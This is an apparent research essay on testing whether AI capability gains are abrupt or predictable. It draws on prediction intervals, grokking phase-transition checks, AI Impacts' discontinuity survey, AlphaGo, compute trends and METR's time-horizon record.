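Extrapolation tests directly whether a change was unpredicted. Researchers fit a curve to the smaller scales, publish a range for the next one, and only then train the agent. For a straight-line fit to $n$ results, the usual 95% prediction interval at a new scale $x_*$ is

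$$\hat y \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_*-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast, $s$ the typical error of the fit, $\bar x$ the average scale, and $t$ a factor that is larger for small samples. Take the first four scores from the earlier series, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, and suppose the network sizes are equally spaced on the chosen axis. The forecast for the fifth is 0.075, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.10. The actual score of 0.80 is far outside it.

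This result rejects the straight line, but it would not surprise someone who had expected an S-curve. The interval allows for noise around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but it assumes that the trend is linear. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most scaling forecasts give only a single number, and proposes a Bayesian method that provides a range. Such a range can also cover uncertainty about the curve's shape, but how well it does so depends on how common sharp bends are in the method's prior assumptions. If they are very rare, the range will be too narrow when the curve does bend sharply.

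Researchers have applied extrapolation to agents more convincingly than any other test on the list. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied simulated robots and other control tasks with three algorithms that learn to estimate future reward. They avoided forecasting the return, which they call "arbitrary and non-smooth", and forecast how much data an agent needs to reach a chosen return $J$:

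$$D_J(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the number of network updates per environment step, $D_{\min}$ is the least data that could suffice, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. For example, if $D_{\min}$ is 100,000 steps, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the second term is 200,000 steps at $\sigma = 1$, the agent needs 300,000 steps. At $\sigma = 4$ it needs only 200,000 steps, though it performs more updates. Fits to small values of $\sigma$ predicted the data needed at larger values. The team also predicted compute requirements and the best value of $\sigma$ for larger budgets.

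These forecasts can succeed even if every agent improves suddenly. If the return jumps from 100 to 800 at step 200,000, the agent reaches targets of 200 and 700 at the same time, and the formula only has to predict that time. The results are therefore evidence that progress is predictable, but they provide little evidence about whether it is sudden.

Averages can make forecasting even easier. *EdgeBench* fitted its S-curve to the first 6.5 of 12 hours of work and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point. Those curves average 134 tasks and count the best result so far, which can never fall. The fit got steadily worse as fewer tasks were averaged, and on single tasks the agents' progress included long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs. When Khatri and colleagues compared training recipes, they fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 16,000, but their score was also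 an average, over 1,000 problems. An extrapolation test for a particular ability needs a separate forecast for that ability.

Publishing the interval in advance also defines what counts as a miss. The Craftax agent of Zheng and colleagues fell 81 Elo points short of its forecast at the largest budget. That is surprising if the forecast allowed for an error of 30 points, but not if it allowed for 100. Choosing the margin after the run leaves too much room for judgement.

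### Whether the transition narrows

Sharpening is the hardest test to pass, because it requires results for systems of several sizes. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the common practice of fitting an S-curve to one training run "necessary but far from sufficient". They set out a series of checks from physics, any of which could have counted against a phase transition.

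They trained small transformers to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a prime $p$. They varied the share of all possible sums in the training data and used $p$ as the size of the system. They argue that network width, depth and parameter count are poor measures of size here, because changing them produces a different kind of learner. Increasing $p$ enlarges the task while everything else stays fixed. Their order parameter was how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions.

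The main experiment covered 13 primes, ten training shares and 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs. As $p$ grew, the change from low to high concentration became narrower. The next check used the Binder cumulant, calculated over seeds from the order parameter $m$:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets mean an average. If every seed gives the same $m$, then $U = 2/3$, and more variation between seeds lowers it. At a real phase transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed at a training share of around 0.39. In a denser follow-up with larger primes, they crossed at around 0.42, and the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

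The last main check tested whether the peak variation between seeds keeps growing with $p$ or levels off, as it would in a smooth crossover. Continued growth fitted better by 11.4 on the Akaike information criterion, and by 16.8 in the follow-up. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. However, the follow-up had only six primes, from 149 to 397, and the researchers tried only one simple formula for levelling off. The variation might still stop growing at larger sizes. The researchers also leave open whether the transition is continuous or has a true gap between its two states.

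*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar sharpening along training time. Across 350 runs on modular arithmetic, learning curves for different values of $p$ nearly coincided after the researchers stretched the time axis by $p^{1/1.444}$, which implies that doubling $p$ narrows the transition by about 38%. Two independent studies therefore found sharpening in a supervised task with a clear measure of size.

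The width of a transition must be measured relative to its location. If doubling the network size halves both the critical setting and the width of the climb, the curve becomes twice as steep only because everything has moved closer to zero. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) measures both the maximum slope and the critical setting. In its networks, the slope grew faster with size than the critical setting shrank, so the transition sharpened even after correcting for its movement.

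The measure of size also depends on the theory behind the test. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) uses the number of network units and examines how abruptly accuracy falls as noise increases. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), the relevant quantity grows with the length of the input sequence. Researchers should justify their choice before the experiment, because trying several measures and reporting the one that produces sharpening creates the same problem as searching for the best break.

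I know of no study that has run all of these checks on a reinforcement learning agent. Jones's Hex experiments come closest because they covered several board sizes. The main rise in Elo was about equally steep on every board, so there is no sign that it sharpens on larger boards. However, the curves followed the best agent at each compute budget, and Jones did not choose Elo as an order parameter.

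The maze agent would suit a proper test. The size could be the side length of the maze, and the setting to vary could be the number of training mazes. Three side lengths, ten maze counts and 20 seeds per combination would take 600 runs, which is practical for small networks. The researchers would first publish their order parameter, perhaps the share of unseen mazes in which the agent backs out of a dead end without entering it again. If the relative width of the transition stayed the same at all three side lengths, as it roughly did in Ding's simulations of collapse, that would count against a phase transition, even if each curve looked steep.

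## Jumps between successive published systems

The tests in the last section work best on runs that differ in only one respect. Forecasters usually have only a list of the best published result at each date, and several things change from one entry to the next. Such a list is still useful because it can cover decades of progress, which no single experiment does.

### A jump measured in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. If a record had been rising by $r$ per year and then goes from $y_0$ to $y_1$ over $\Delta t$ years, the size of the jump in years is

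$$\frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - \Delta t$$

In an example from AI Impacts, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new system now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. A discontinuity counts as large only if it is at least 100 years. If the old rate had been 1.9 units a year instead of 2, the same jump would have counted as large.

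The shape of the assumed trend matters even more than its rate. AI Impacts found eleven jumps worth more than ten years of progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed a linear or exponential trend. It found none when it assumed a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than an exponential.

The survey covered 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to the speed of transatlantic messages. Fifteen had at least one large jump. Only ten events produced large jumps that the researchers judged to be clear breaks from a well-established trend. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

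Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. One was the Elo rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, when most leading programs relied on conventional search and did not learn from reward. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Only two years of earlier results were available, which is very little data for estimating a trend.

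### Go before and after AlphaGo

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in all five formal games before its better-known match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) examined how much of the jump remained after accounting for hardware.

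On DeepMind's chart, AlphaGo stood far above Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The chart showed the single-machine version, which used 48 processors and 8 graphics processors (GPUs). With only 1 GPU, it would have been only slightly above the older programs, which ran on at most about 36 processors in the cases Brundage could find. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, had an Elo rating well over 3,000, compared with about 2,200 for the smallest. Hardware therefore accounted for a difference of at least 800 points, enough for an expected score of 99%.

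This was the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, so the comparison gives little information about training compute. The new methods may still account for a substantial part of the lead, since AlphaGo's neural networks beat every earlier program even without searching through future moves, which the earlier programs did. Brundage suggests running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, which would show how much of the lead came from better methods. Training data may also have contributed, since AlphaGo learned partly from a large collection of human games. Brundage had not compared this collection with the data used for earlier programs.

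Measured in years, AlphaGo's jump was smaller than much of the commentary implied. Crazy Stone's designer had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to take about another decade, but a 2011 extrapolation had predicted superhuman Go in four years, a forecast Brundage considers only one year off. He allows that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend for small teams on small budgets, which would still be less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

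### Atari and the choice of average

Atari results are usually put on a common scale. *performance trends in ai* (2017) gives the formula:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a professional human tester gets 100%. Brundage found that agents were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, the median score across games was well above 100%, and the mean was around 600%.

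A few games with very high scores can produce such a gap. An agent that scores 90%, 100%, 120%, 150% and 2,540% on five games has a median of 120% and a mean of 600%. If a new agent doubles only the last score, the mean rises to 1,108% and the median stays at 120%. A chart of record means would then show a large jump, even though the agent improved on only one game.

### Budgets, algorithms and gaps in the record

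Records often jump because the new system trained on far more data. The Craftax agent, for example, trained on 34 times as many frames as its predecessor. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) discusses an estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, with the compute used in the largest experiments doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, a system published a year later would use about 11 times as much compute.

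Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they get more out of the same compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a review for Google DeepMind, collects estimates of both. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective compute roughly 11-fold each year.

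Irregular publication makes such growth appear as steps. For illustration, suppose that effective compute for Hex agents grew 11-fold a year and that they gained 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, as in Jones's experiments. If a new system were published every year, each would beat the last by a little over 500 points. If nobody published for two years, the next record would be more than 1,000 points higher, even though growth had not sped up. Plotting results against effective compute would remove this step, but a new algorithm's contribution to effective compute must be estimated, usually after its results are known.

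### The case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues base part of DeepMind's safety strategy on an assumption they call approximate continuity. They expect general AI capabilities to improve fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time, because these inputs could start growing much faster.

The review covered existing studies, nearly all of them on language models. In one, forecasts of broad benchmark scores for models with ten times the compute were off by at most 20 percentage points. In another, forecasts made with one-twentieth of the target model's compute predicted its average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point. Performance on individual tasks was often much less predictable.

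Even on individual tasks, the review found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. The two it describes, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, both involved an increase in training compute of roughly ten times or more. Hindsight Neglect comes from a contest that sought tasks on which larger models do worse. The review concludes that very large jumps are rare, particularly when the models tested are close together in scale.

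That conclusion follows partly from arithmetic, since spacing models more closely makes the steps on any continuous curve smaller. The informative part is that a rise from chance to mastery seldom fits within the increase in compute between one model and the next. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, although a single developer may make that increase in one release.

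General capability should also change more smoothly than performance on single tasks because, if progress consists of many partly independent advances, their irregularities tend to cancel out. Where several abilities are needed together, the slowest to improve limits overall performance, so a breakthrough in one of them has a limited effect. Shah and colleagues argue that this also limits the danger from a narrow jump, because a harmful plan usually needs many abilities. The argument is much weaker when the ability that jumps is the only one still missing.

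The review acknowledges other weaknesses, including CSET's concern about smooth metrics that researchers find only after seeing a jump. Most studies also keep the tools and prompts around a model fixed. If someone outside the laboratory discovers a much better way to use a public model, its users could suddenly gain new abilities without any further training of the model.

### The case for expecting jumps

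At least one heavily funded field has seen an enormous jump. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight, though it found no clear progress in the energy released per unit of cost. The weapons relied on a new physical process, so nobody could have predicted the jump from the years of steady improvement in chemical explosives. A new training method could cause a similar jump in agents' capabilities. Shah and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

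The best-known argument for abrupt progress in AI is that returns could compound once AI systems improve their own designs. Shah and colleagues discuss a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and accept that this feedback could drastically accelerate progress over time. But they count automated research as an input, so capability could grow explosively within months and still improve smoothly relative to the effort behind it.

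This makes the assumption hard to refute. Anyone can attribute a sudden rise by date to a rise in research effort, unless someone has measured that effort separately. The distinction is also of limited help to people who have to respond in calendar time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work in such a period.

### The trend in time horizons

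The most closely watched record for current agents comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. These agents are language models with tools for tasks such as writing and running code, and reinforcement learning is now a major part of their training. METR measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

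Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated slower doubling times of around 210 days over the long run and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring a much bigger leap that year, but saw only somewhat faster progress.

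A smoothly rising time horizon can hide abrupt progress on individual tasks, as can other averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The improvement needed to multiply an agent's time horizon by a given factor also depends on where the horizon starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger one. On a plot of horizons, the first increase could easily be mistaken for a jump in capability.

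### Recognising a departure from the trend

AI Impacts' criterion is of little use here because the trend is so steep. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 10 billion. A jump thousands of times smaller could still disrupt people's plans.

A forecast with a published margin works better if the measurements are precise enough. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about 5 hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

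Over two and a half months, the long-run trend implies a rise from 5 hours to 6.4, and the faster trend implies a rise to 8.1. An estimate of 12 hours is about six months ahead of the long-run trend and two months ahead of the faster one, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both forecasts. With the same relative margin, an estimate would have had to exceed about 18 hours to rule out even the faster trend. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, so the test could hardly have confirmed a departure even if there had been one. The 27 hours reported in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, though the tasks had changed by then.

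Changing the tasks can alter the trend. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, the time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Errors that affect all models alike distort the trend less, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

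A forecaster also has to distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. If $h$ is the horizon and something changes at time $t_0$, the trend afterwards can be written as

$$\log_2 h(t) = a + bt + c + d\,(t - t_0)$$

where $a + bt$ is the old trend, $c$ the one-off jump in doublings, and $d$ the change in slope. Suppose the old rate was one doubling every seven months. If the rate itself doubles, the horizon after seven months is twice what the old trend predicted, exactly as it would be after a one-off doubling. Only later models can tell the two apart, and a change-point fit needs several of them.

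Recent data from Anthropic show how hard it is to tell a jump from a faster trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models, also fits well if the slope rises to 1.63 times its earlier value.

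The combined record of all developers can also mislead when developers speed up at different times. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The record on this index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI, which then held the record. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and then took the lead. Nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same effect of reinforcement learning, arriving later. On this reading, each company sped up once and the record followed whichever was ahead, so the field as a whole did not speed up twice, to four times its original pace.

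### What developers and testers leave out

METR's trend line includes only models that beat every earlier one, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes. This favours lucky measurements. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings. If two equally good models had independent errors of that size, the higher estimate would on average be half a doubling too high, or nearly two months of progress at the current rate. The bias is probably smaller, because models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors. Still, a lucky record can create a false plateau, because slightly better models may fail to beat it and be left off the line.

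METR also tells readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. Each omission makes the next step on the chart larger. A model may also be released long after it was trained, so a developer that holds back several improvements and releases them together will appear to have made one leap.

Outside testers can fill some of these gaps if developers let them publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Readers therefore have only a small part of the data for judging whether the acceleration was a jump, a change of slope or both.
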